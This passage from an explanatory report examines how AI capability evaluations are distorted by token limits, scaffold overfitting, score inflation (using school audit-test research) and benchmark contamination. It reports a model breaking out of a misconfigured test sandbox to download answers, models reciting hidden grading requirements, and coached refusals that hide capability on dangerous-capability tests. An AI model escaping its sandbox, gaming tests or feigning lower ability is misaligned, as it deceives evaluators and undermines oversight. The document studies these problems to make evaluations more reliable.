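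Newer models gained less from splitting a fixed amount of compute across several attempts. On FrontierMath, the three newest did better with one long attempt, perhaps because they had become good enough at correcting their own mistakes that they didn't need to start again.

### Scores that keep rising with the budget

Testers can plot score against token budget using only long attempts. They record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded, then calculate what the score would have been if they had stopped it earlier. This assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit.

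McFadyen and colleagues used this method to compare each benchmark's usual budget with a larger one. The last column is a rough calculation from their results, and assumes that the score rises by the same amount each time the budget is multiplied by ten:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
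| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On TerminalBench, the larger token budget was barely larger than the usual one, which is why the gain appears close to zero. All six models were still improving when their tokens ran out. HealthBench scores did not improve with more tokens, at least with this scaffold. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems.

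Cyber tests show some of the steepest gains from more compute per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed AISI's results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, where all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. On The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, three of five models were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Sonnet 4.5 had got stuck early, and Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of the steps.

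AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) found that about 8% of the tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens before any attempt succeeded. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points, a logarithmic pattern similar to that of SAT coaching. An attempt with the full 50-million-token budget cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model. A government institute or a developer can afford that, and cost would become an obstacle only if testers needed several more doublings.

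Testers could choose a limit by looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the study, proposed this measure. Take these invented figures for one task:

| Limit per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2% | $100 |
| $10 | 20% | $50 |
| $40 | 25% | $160 |

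AISI suggests that the lowest point, here $10, is where testers can get the most information without overspending. That limit is reasonable for predicting what criminals will do routinely, since they have to make a profit, but it is too low for estimating the most a model can do. A government that wants access to one particular network would readily pay $160, and the success rate is higher at that limit.

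More spending doesn't help with every security task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success rose with spending on Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag tasks, but did not meaningfully improve on a defensive test where agents investigated attacks using security records. There, agents often spent the extra money on more searches after missing the important clue. If this holds more widely, larger budgets will help attackers more than defenders, but two benchmarks are weak evidence for that.

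### How a fixed limit distorts the trend

Token budgets also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first and makes the horizon look shorter. For example, The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

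AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses a stricter horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' horizon on its capture-the-flag tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A tester who kept the old limit for consistency would therefore underestimate both the newest models and the rate of progress.

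The 14-hour figure is uncertain. AISI puts the longest task in its suite at 12 hours, so any longer horizon depends on extrapolation. The newest models solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, so those tasks can't measure what a larger token budget would add.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set. Models did worse on work that requires judgement than on coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Extra attempts would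 probably help less with such work, because someone would still have to read every design to find a good one.

### Testers who overfit to their own test

Testers who work hard on elicitation can make a model look better than it is. Suppose they try 20 versions of a scaffold on the same 50 tasks, and the model has a 40% chance of solving any task with any version. Through luck alone, the best version will typically score about 53%. If the testers report that score, they have overfitted, or tuned their method to the peculiarities of these tasks. The same scaffold would score 40% on average on 50 new tasks.

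Overfitting can also happen without luck. A tester reads the failed attempts, notices that several flags were hidden inside image files, and adds "always check the images" to the prompt. The score goes up because the tester has passed on something they learned from the test. This is a kind of leakage, even though the model never saw the test questions in training.

The usual remedy is to tune the scaffold on one set of tasks, called the development set, and use another set for the final score. Wei and colleagues split 90 tasks into 54 for development and 36 for testing, with a similar mix of difficulty in each. They had the model redesign its own scaffold, guided only by its scores on the development set. The best redesigns also did better on the test set, so the improvement wasn't just overfitting, though scores varied a lot between redesigns.

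The AI Security Institute has made such precautions part of a standard protocol for elicitation experiments. Researchers establish a baseline to measure how much a technique adds, and decide what type of analysis to do. They run a pilot study, which can expose a broken tool before it ruins an expensive experiment. They guard against leakage and account for differences between development and test tasks. A good scaffold may look useless if it was developed mostly on cryptography tasks and tested mostly on website tasks. Researchers also report techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them and can more easily see how many were tried before one worked.

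The protocol also covers basic work such as fixing egregious failures and checking that the model uses its tools properly. This work is as important as avoiding overfitting, because a team with careful statistics but a broken command line will get a precise score that is much too low.

Tuning an agent on the test tasks is legitimate when an attacker could do the same to a real target. Wei and colleagues' agent rewrote its instructions for each test task after failing it, using only the knowledge that it had failed. Someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer would also know when an attempt had failed. They wouldn't know where a tester had seen the flag (the hidden string that proves a task is solved), so tuning that uses this knowledge isn't legitimate.

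### Whether the scaffold's contribution belongs to the model

Suppose a pupil scores 60% on a mathematics exam without a calculator and 90% with one. There is a good case for treating 90% as the pupil's own score, because the pupil still has to choose which numbers to divide, and a calculator would do little for someone who had never studied mathematics. The benefit of a scaffold similarly depends on the model using it. When AISI ran different models in the same type of scaffold, newer models made much more use of long attempts than older ones, so the scaffold alone can't explain the results.

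If the exam tests long division, however, the calculator does what the examiner wants to measure. A scaffold can do the same if it contains a ready-made exploit or an expert's step-by-step attack plan. The score then mostly reflects the expert's ability. Wei and colleagues excluded outside knowledge from their experiments partly because including it would have made it harder to tell how much of the risk came from the model.

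Testers can find out how much a model contributes by running an older, weaker model in the same scaffold. Suppose a new model solves 20% of tasks alone and 60% with the scaffold. If an older public model solves 15% with the same scaffold, the new model is essential to the result. If the older model solves 55%, the scaffold accounts for most of the result, and withholding the new model would do little to protect anyone. Such comparisons are valid only if they change one thing at a time. To illustrate the effect of a weaker scaffold, Gringras and Salahshoor give an example in which 53% of performance is retained, but they acknowledge that the comparison also switches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

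A capability threshold concerns what a certain kind of user could do, so testers should usually include the scaffolds available to that user. For a novice, these include any scaffold they can download, but not a plan that only an expert could write, unless an expert has published it.

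## Score inflation in schools and the tests that detect it

Testers who tune a scaffold to 50 tasks may find that the improvement disappears on 50 new ones. The same thing can happen across a school system when officials judge schools by one test for years. Education researchers call this score inflation, which means that scores rise more than the ability they are used to measure.

Score inflation is possible because a test covers only a sample of its subject. Examiners can't ask about all of eighth-grade mathematics in an hour, so they ask a few dozen questions and treat the score as an estimate of how pupils would do on the rest. The estimate is fair only if pupils know the sampled material about as well as everything else. If the same topics come up every year, teachers will notice and spend more time on them.

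Suppose a subject has 100 topics, a test always covers the same 40, and pupils know half of each group. Teachers then shift their time, until pupils know 70% of the tested topics and 40% of the others. The test score has risen from 50% to 70%, but knowledge of the whole subject has risen only to

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%

Anyone who reads the score as a measure of the whole subject will believe that pupils gained 20 points when they gained 2.

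### Reallocation, coaching and cheating

Daniel Koretz and Laura Hamilton, who study educational testing, distinguish three kinds of preparation that can inflate scores. One of these, reallocation, moves teaching time towards what the test emphasises, as in the example above. This can be desirable, since a state that adds fractions to its test presumably wants schools to teach more fractions. But it inflates scores when the material that loses teaching time is also part of what the score is supposed to represent. The harm is easy to miss because pupils do learn the tested topics. Similarly, when researchers chose pretraining text to suit one AI benchmark, scores on other benchmarks often fell.

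Coaching, in Koretz and Hamilton's narrower sense, concentrates on details of the test. By Pythagoras' theorem, for example, the sides of a right-angled triangle satisfy a² + b² = c². Examiners like whole-number answers, and few sets of small whole numbers fit the equation, so some test-preparation advice tells pupils to memorise just two, 3-4-5 and 5-12-13, and to look out for their multiples. A pupil who sees short sides of 6 and 8 can then answer 10 without knowing the theorem, but will be stuck if the short sides are 4 and 5, because the answer is √41.

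Cheating includes showing pupils the questions in advance and correcting their answer sheets afterwards. It can raise scores without anyone learning anything.

### A second test that nobody prepared for

Researchers detect inflation with an audit test, a second test that measures the same construct but that pupils had no reason or chance to prepare for. If pupils have really improved, their scores on the audit test should rise too.

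Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) give an early example in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*. They studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district that they agreed not to name. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which they call Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B, and the typical school's mathematics score dropped by about half a school year. Part of the drop came from Test B's newer, more demanding national norms. By 1990, three years after the drop, the score had recovered, which looked like real progress.

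The researchers gave Test C again in 1990, to 840 pupils in 36 schools. They also gave other pupils a new test that covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions and questions with several right answers. Such questions are harder, so the researchers first used results from two other districts to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. The table gives the mathematics results in months of a ten-month school year:

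| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Test C in 1990 against Test C in 1986, typical school | 4 months lower |
| Test C against Test B in 1990, typical school | 6 months lower |
| Test C against Test B in 1990, same pupils | 7 months lower |
| New test against Test B, same pupils | 7 months lower |
| Another version of Test B against Test B, same pupils | 1 month lower |

Pupils had no reason to try hard on the researchers' tests, and the last row is a check on whether this mattered. The other version of Test B didn't count either, yet pupils did almost as well on it as on the real test, so low effort seems unlikely to explain gaps of six or seven months. The check is imperfect because only 136 pupils took that version in mathematics, and they took it a few weeks after the real test, so practice could have hidden some loss of effort.

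Overall, mathematics scores were inflated by about half a school year. Reading results were less consistent, with gaps ranging from zero to four months.

Later studies mostly used a federal test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), as the audit test. It is given to a sample of pupils in each state, and schools have little to gain from preparing for it. Koretz and Sheila Barron compared it with Kentucky's state test in the 1990s. Fourth-graders' reading scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while their NAEP scores didn't rise at all. In mathematics, gains on the state test were about four times those on NAEP. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reported a survey in which Kentucky teachers attributed the early gains much more to test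 preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

Rapidly rising test scores in Texas became known as the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth-graders' reading gains between 1994 and 1998 on the state test and on NAEP, the national assessment. Depending on the ethnic group, scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test and by about 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. Across grades and subjects, state gains were roughly two to six times the NAEP gains. The gap between black and white pupils shrank on the state test but widened slightly on NAEP. In two similar comparisons in New York, state gains were about three and seven times as large.

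Some of the Texan improvement was real, since fourth-graders' mathematics scores on NAEP rose substantially more than the national average. An audit test gives a rough idea of how much of a gain carries over to other questions, but it doesn't divide gains into true and false ones.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. But schools' average scores on the state mathematics test had a correlation of 0.02 with their averages on another mathematics test taken a few weeks later. The researchers were reluctant to generalise from 20 schools in one part of the state, but if the pattern is common, inflation can distort the ranking of schools as well as raise the average.

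### Audit questions inside the main test

A separate audit test is often unavailable, and when one exists, low effort can distort its results. A self-monitoring assessment avoids both problems by placing unfamiliar audit questions inside the main test. Pupils answer them in the same sitting and don't know which questions are for the audit.

Audit questions can depart from the usual ones in four ways:

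- They can cover a part of the curriculum that the test normally leaves out.
- They can cover a neglected part of a topic that the test does include, such as irregular shapes when the usual questions all use regular ones.
- They can present familiar mathematics in another form, such as a graph in place of an equation.
- They can change an incidental detail, such as asking pupils to write an answer when they normally choose one.

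The first two are aimed at reallocation and the last two at coaching.

Audit questions may be harder than ordinary ones for reasons unrelated to preparation, so testers need a comparison group. Suppose pupils in schools under little pressure get 70% of the ordinary questions and 60% of the audit questions right, while pupils in schools under heavy pressure get 80% and 55%. The audit questions seem to be about 10 points harder for everyone, so the other 15 points of the 25-point gap in the high-pressure schools are a sign of inflation. If the low-pressure schools also prepare for the test, as most schools do, this method will underestimate inflation.

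Researchers tried audit questions in New York's mathematics tests, where earlier work had found score inflation. The questions worked as intended in many of the trials, and the gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions was related to factors that earlier research had linked to test preparation. These results are encouraging for a first attempt, but the method can't show that scores are sound because it didn't always detect known inflation.

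The method would suit AI evaluations because developers could mix audit tasks into a test without a second testing programme. They could also measure each task's natural difficulty more easily than schools can, by running it on older models that nobody trained for that kind of test.

### Combining a biased test with an imprecise one

When a state test and an audit test such as NAEP disagree, either may be misleading. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils in each state for a given grade and subject, so much of the change in a state's average from one round to the next is chance. State tests cover almost every pupil, but their scores may be inflated. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimates how the two are related and how best to combine them.

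Their model assumes that each state has a true two-year change on NAEP and a true two-year change on its own test. Researchers observe each true change plus random error. Because the size of the sampling error is known, the model can subtract its effect and estimate both the correlation between the true changes and the bias, which is how much more the average state gains on its own test than on NAEP.

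Using 628 pairs of changes between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic period, reardon and colleagues estimate a bias of 0.045 standard deviations every two years. For the 327 pairs since 2015, the estimate is 0.049. That is about half of what earlier studies found, and equivalent to about 5 points on an SAT section. The bias may not all be inflation, because states write their tests to match what their schools teach, and pupils may really have improved at things that NAEP doesn't measure.

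The correlation is 0.47 over the whole period and 0.61 since 2015. Both are probably too low because they don't account for error in how states link one year's scale to the next. With plausible amounts of this error, the correlation since 2015 would be between 0.70 and 0.87.

The model then predicts a state's true NAEP change from its own test:

predicted NAEP change = average NAEP change + k × (state's change − average state change)

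Since 2015, the average changes have been −0.008 on NAEP and 0.041 on state tests, and k is about 0.22. A state that reports a gain of 0.141 is 0.1 above the average, so its predicted NAEP change is −0.008 + 0.022, or about 0.014. The formula keeps less than a quarter of whatever is unusual about a state's result. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The table shows the typical error of five ways to estimate a state's true NAEP change since 2015:

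| Estimate based on | Typical error (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| State change as reported | 0.087 |
| State change minus the average bias | 0.072 |
| NAEP change as reported | 0.046 |
| State change with shrinkage | 0.025 |
| Both tests with shrinkage | 0.022 |

Subtracting the average bias reduces the error, but most of it remains, because the gap between the true changes on the two tests varies from state to state. Uneven inflation could cause this variation, and so could real differences in what pupils learned. Combining both tests with shrinkage gives half the error of using NAEP alone, even though one of the two is biased.

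Most of that improvement, however, comes from the shrinkage. True NAEP changes differ so little between states that predicting the average for every state would give an error of only about 0.032. By the same formulas, applying shrinkage to NAEP alone would reduce its error to about 0.025, and adding the state test would reduce it further to 0.022. The state test is more useful in years without NAEP, when it is the only new evidence.

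AI evaluators could combine a large public benchmark that may have leaked with a small set of fresh tasks in the same way. They would need results on both from many models to estimate k, and would have to assume that a new model's developer had prepared for the benchmark about as much as earlier developers did. Even among states, the bias was almost zero in 2011–13 but 0.085 in 2013–15, although few states had usable data for the second period. Shrinkage is also risky for a safety decision because it treats unusual results as partly luck. This reduces the average error, but the model that most needs safeguards may be one with unusual results.

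### Phelps's objections

Richard Phelps, who has worked in test development, rejects much of this research. He accepts that inflation is real and common but denies that high stakes cause it. *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, his 2017 review of a book by Koretz, calls motivation "a mortal threat" to audit studies, because pupils' effort on tests that don't count varies with age, sex and ethnicity.

Klein and colleagues have a good reply to the objection about low effort when the evidence is a trend. If low effort lowers NAEP scores by 0.2 standard deviations in both 1994 and 1998, it doesn't affect the gain between them. Effort would have to fall between the two years to produce the Texas results. The reply doesn't cover the 1991 study, in which Test C counted in 1986 but not in 1990. The defence there depends on pupils having done well on the other version of Test B, which didn't count either. Audit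 questions inside the main test are a better answer to the objection, because pupils have the same reason to try on every question.

Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, attributes score inflation to lax test security. In 1987 John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, reported that every state was scoring above the national average on commercial elementary school tests. Phelps points out that all but one of the tests Cannell examined had no formal consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. But schools often used the same questions year after year, and teachers could look at them beforehand.

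Phelps's statistical evidence for this is weak. In Cannell's data, adjusted for states' NAEP results, states with tight security exceeded the national average by 8.9 percentile points and states with lax security by 10.6. When Phelps controlled for other factors in the 20 states with complete data, security had no significant effect. High stakes were associated with about 6 points less inflation, though with so few states this could be due to chance. He acknowledges that some states may have described the security of a different test from the one with inflated scores.

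Lax security gives educators the opportunity to inflate scores and pressure gives them a motive, so the two explanations are compatible. Phelps himself thinks that administrators used the inflated scores to make themselves look good, and the disagreement is partly about whether that counts as a "stake". Tighter security would stop teachers from seeing the questions in advance, but it wouldn't stop them from studying old papers. Texas wrote a new test each year and published the old one, and the new questions closely resembled the old ones. The Texas evidence can't rule out cheating, though, because teachers gave the test to their own pupils.

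Phelps also disputes that tests sample their subjects, because state test developers write at least one question for every item in the curriculum. But one question about Pythagoras' theorem is still a sample of the questions examiners could ask about it, and the 3-4-5 trick works even if the theorem comes up every year. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, likewise argues that matching a test to the curriculum does not by itself prevent inflation.

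His strongest point may be that we should expect different tests to give different results. The publishers of Tests B and C made their own choices about what to cover, and teaching in the district could have changed between 1986 and 1990 for good reasons. Pupils' results on the new test partly answer this objection, since they still scored seven months lower on it even though it matched Test B's content. The objection is harder to answer for NAEP, and reardon and colleagues leave open how much of the bias they estimate is inflation. An audit result is weak without a good argument that both tests measure the same construct.

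### Pressure to score low

Schools want high scores, so pressure on a school test nearly always pushes scores up. An AI developer may want a high score on a public benchmark to attract customers, but a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation to avoid delays and expensive safeguards. The two tests may measure the same skill. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws can help companies fix them and help attackers exploit them.

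All three kinds of preparation have a counterpart that lowers scores. A developer can reallocate training away from a dangerous subject, as OpenAI did when it filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training text. To the extent that the model never learns the subject, its low score is accurate. A developer can also coach a model to refuse questions that look like the test but still answer the same questions when they are reworded. Testers can cheat by choosing a scaffold or token budget they know is inadequate. Scores can also be too low without dishonesty, because a team under deadline has little reason to keep looking for a better prompt once it has a convenient result.

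Audit tests also lose their value more easily in AI. NAEP remains useful because teachers have no reason to prepare pupils for it, but published test questions can end up in a model's training data by accident. AI testers therefore need fresh versions of their benchmarks.

An audit test with unfamiliar questions could detect coached refusals, because the model would do better on the audit than on the main test. It would not detect weak elicitation, because a poor scaffold lowers both scores by similar amounts. To detect weak elicitation, an auditor could have a second team test the model on the same questions, with a larger elicitation budget and nothing to gain from a low score.

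## When test material is in the training data

Published AI tests are hard to keep out of the training data of later models. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, and that developers gather much of their training text from the same websites. Once a model has trained on a test, its score partly measures memory.

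### From the exact question to general knowledge

Suppose people taking a baking test read about a sponge cake that sank after the cook opened the oven early, and must explain what went wrong. The training material closest to the test is that question with its answer, followed by a paraphrase or translation of it. A blog post about the same cake is a published solution, which gives the answer without the question. A good baking textbook is furthest from the test and teaches the ability the testers want to measure.

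*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents an extreme case of the closest kind of exposure. Researchers gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model from Baidu, a problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The model solved it and then wrote out the next four problems in order, with their official solutions. It also reproduced a misspelling of "example".

Coding tests commonly use problems whose solutions have already been published. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of bugs that programmers had already fixed in public code, so the fixes were online before the benchmark existed.

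A test's marking scheme can leak into training data too. One task in Terminal-Bench asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and hidden tests check that each voice stays within a certain range. The instructions don't mention these ranges, but when researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the instructions, it gave all four ranges. An automated judge also found likely hidden rules in the model's ordinary work on 14% of tasks, compared with 2% for its predecessor.

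### Why leaks are hard to find

The simplest check is to search the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. Developers can do this, but outsiders rarely have the data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that the search misses paraphrases, and *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) warns that different formatting can hide even a direct copy. So although a match is good evidence of exposure, finding none is weak evidence that the test is clean.

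An embedding search can find paraphrases because it turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. But passages on the same subject also get similar numbers, even if neither is copied from the other. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, asked 21 models to recall items from well-known questionnaires on personality and values, and used embeddings to compare the answers with the real items. The average similarity was 0.31, about the same as the 0.32 for a generic description of the trait behind each item. GPT-5 reached 0.56, so the method can pick out strong cases, but on a biology test, a leaked question would be hard to tell from a textbook paragraph on the same topic.

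Some test creators put a canary string, a unique random code, in their files. Developers can then filter out any document that contains the code, and testers can check whether a model can reproduce it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends this kind of strict filtering, along with password protection for the files. However, someone who copies a question into a forum post usually leaves out the code, so filtering can miss the copy.

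Other methods check for unusually confident predictions. Training a model on a text raises the probability it assigns to each word of that text. If a model assigns much higher probability to the test questions than to similar new ones, it was probably trained on them.

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detection methods, several based on confidence, on leaks they had created. They split each of six mathematics and science benchmarks in half and trained models on one half, using worked solutions from a stronger model. They measured how often each method rated a random leaked question as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect method would score 100%, and guessing would score 50%.

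The first experiment used a small Qwen model that was still learning to reason. Training on clean problems raised its average score by 11.3 points, and adding the leaked questions raised it by another 8.8. The best detector was right 89% of the time, but it required information about the training data that outsiders don't have. A simpler method based on confidence was right 75% of the time.

The researchers then gave the model a short round of reinforcement learning on clean problems, a step that developers of reasoning models take anyway. The two detectors' scores fell to 80% and 61%. The model still benefited from the leak, scoring 5 points higher than a copy with the same training but no leaked questions. Much of the drop in detection came from clipping, a common limit on how far one training step can change a model. When the researchers removed the limit, the simpler detector lost 2 points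 instead of 14.

The second experiment used four models that could already reason, and trained them on the leaked half as a final step. Their average scores rose by 2.7, 4.8, 9.4 and 11.8 points. The best detector was right only about 60% of the time. The models' confidence rose about as much on the clean half as on the leaked half. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned how to reason about such questions, rather than memorising particular answers. If so, some of the extra score was real ability, and a detector that looks for memorisation would miss the leak.

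### Getting a model to recite the test

Reciting a test question is stronger evidence that a model saw it in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a check of four base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a different question as leaked only if the model wrote out that whole question and its official answer, neither of which was in the prompt.

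ERNIE recited 96% of HumanEval and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. But an exact match doesn't prove that a model memorized the question. All four models produced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, whose questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can sometimes write the second question by altering the first.

The researchers then marked every recited question wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. But marking a question wrong assumes the model couldn't have solved it without the leak. On HumanEval, ERNIE's adjusted score was below 4%, yet it solved all six problems it didn't recite. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, it solved about 86% of the questions it didn't recite, compared with 91% overall. Either ERNIE is good at these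 tasks, or it had seen those questions too and the check missed them. The adjusted score is therefore a poor estimate of ability, though it is useful as a warning.

### Fresh and disguised versions

Testers can also measure the effect of exposure without finding the leak by giving models a fresh version of the test, much as schools use audit tests. An early example is GSM1k, a set of new problems written in 2024 to resemble GSM8K. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) reports that some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

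*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applies the idea to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. With four tries per question, one model could answer 44.5% of BrowseComp without searching. The new version has 335 questions, each of which depends on something published in the previous 90 days, and without search every model scored below 2%. People found the two versions about equally hard, solving 30% of the old questions and 31% of the new ones. With search, all 11 models did worse on the new version, and some changed rank. For example, GLM 5.1 fell from 68.0 to 33.9, while DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 51.4 to 37.6 and overtook it.

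Much of this drop probably comes from general knowledge rather than leaked questions. That knowledge distorts a test of search skill, because a model can guess the answer and use the web only to confirm it. In a test of biological knowledge, though, what the model already knows would be part of what the testers want to measure.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, kept the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but disguised the code. They reworded the bug reports, reordered the files' contents and rewrote some of the code without changing what it did. They also renamed things, so that "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite", which lowered scores the most. The disguise could have made the tasks harder for any model, so they also applied it to tasks newer than the models. Scores on those tasks didn't drop, although the agents took more steps. This is good evidence that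 the drop on the older tasks came from familiarity.

MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of tasks from another coding benchmark, DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on it, and both did worse than on DeepSWE, though some of the modified tasks may be harder.

| Original test | New version | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | New problems of the same kind | Up to 8 |
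| BrowseComp | Questions about recent facts | 13.8 to 35.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Same tasks in disguised code | 6.0 to 14.4 |
| DeepSWE | Changed requirements or starting code | 13.3 and 15.8 |

The drops vary so much between models that testers can't correct an old score by subtracting a standard amount. They have to run the fresh version on each model.

### What became of SWE-bench Verified

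In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks that experts had selected from a larger set. The company tracks progress on such tasks under its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

One reason was leakage. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. The other reason was bad marking. OpenAI checked 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59% of them. For example, some tests accepted a solution only if it included a specific function name that wasn't in the instructions.

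A model that remembered the official fix could pass a flawed task that a good programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a setting that the hidden tests required and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Testers could check for leaked answers by including a few tasks that nobody can pass without inside knowledge, since a model that passes them has probably seen the answers.

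OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found less leakage there, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The paper estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, yet the best models had reached 80.3%. To score that high, even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones, either because the tests were lax or because it knew the hidden requirements. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has since switched to DeepSWE, which uses private code to reduce the risk of leakage.

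### Answers found during the test

An agent with web access may find a test's answers while taking it, even if it never trained on them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three degrees of exposure. The agent's search may return pages about the benchmark, the agent may read a page that contains the question, or it may read one that contains both the question and the answer.

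With web access, an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set taken from medical exams. Web access raised its score from 72% to 87%, but the agent also found legitimate medical information, so only part of that gain came from leaked answers.

The researchers estimate that exposure inflated scores by up to 4 points, with the largest effect on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions and its score on those for which its searches returned no suspicious pages, but the two groups may differ in difficulty. The agent found a full answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points.

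Cybersecurity agents can also obtain the answers during a test. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), a misconfigured test environment let Kimi K3 reach the internet, where it downloaded the answers.

Blocking the internet stops a model from looking up the test's answers, but it also removes a tool that real attackers have. If testers want to know what someone could do with a model and a browser, they should leave the web available, block sites that contain the answers, and review the sessions, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The model should still be able to read manuals for the target software, since that is part of the ability being tested.

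### Tests of dangerous abilities

Many dangerous-capability tests have the same weaknesses. WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, is free to download. Cybench takes its challenges from past hacking competitions, whose participants often publish their solutions. Several biology tests are public too, including some that OpenAI used to retrain gpt-oss.

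Developers and governments also keep private question sets, but running a test can expose its questions. Li and Flanigan describe a financial dataset on which later versions of GPT-3 did surprisingly well, even though its creators published it after the models' training data was collected. The creators had tried the questions on earlier GPT-3 models, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI trained on those submissions. An outside tester who sends private questions to a company's model therefore needs an agreement that the company won't keep or train on them.

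When OpenAI suspected that leaked exploits had helped GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, it also reported results on newer flaws. Those results are more useful than a developer's statement that it removed test questions from the training data, because they show how the model did without the suspected help.

### When the memory is the danger

In most tests, a memorised answer is a false sign of ability. But if a model has memorised a hazardous procedure and can explain it to a novice, that knowledge is itself dangerous. Removing every question whose subject matter appeared in training would then hide the capability that the testers are trying to measure. That capability includes what the model learned from hazardous content in training, but not its familiarity with the test questions themselves.

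Testers can separate the two by writing new questions that need the same knowledge. In the baking example, the published question asks why the cake sank. A new question might ask what to tell a cook who wants to look at a cake after ten minutes. It depends on the same fact, but the memorised answer doesn't fit it. Testers should also ask about other facts that are equally obscure and that the published test never covered. Three models with the same score on the published test could then turn out to be very different, as in these invented results:

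| Model | Published questions | New questions, same facts | New questions, other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 90% | 85% | 30% |
| C | 90% | 85% | 85% |

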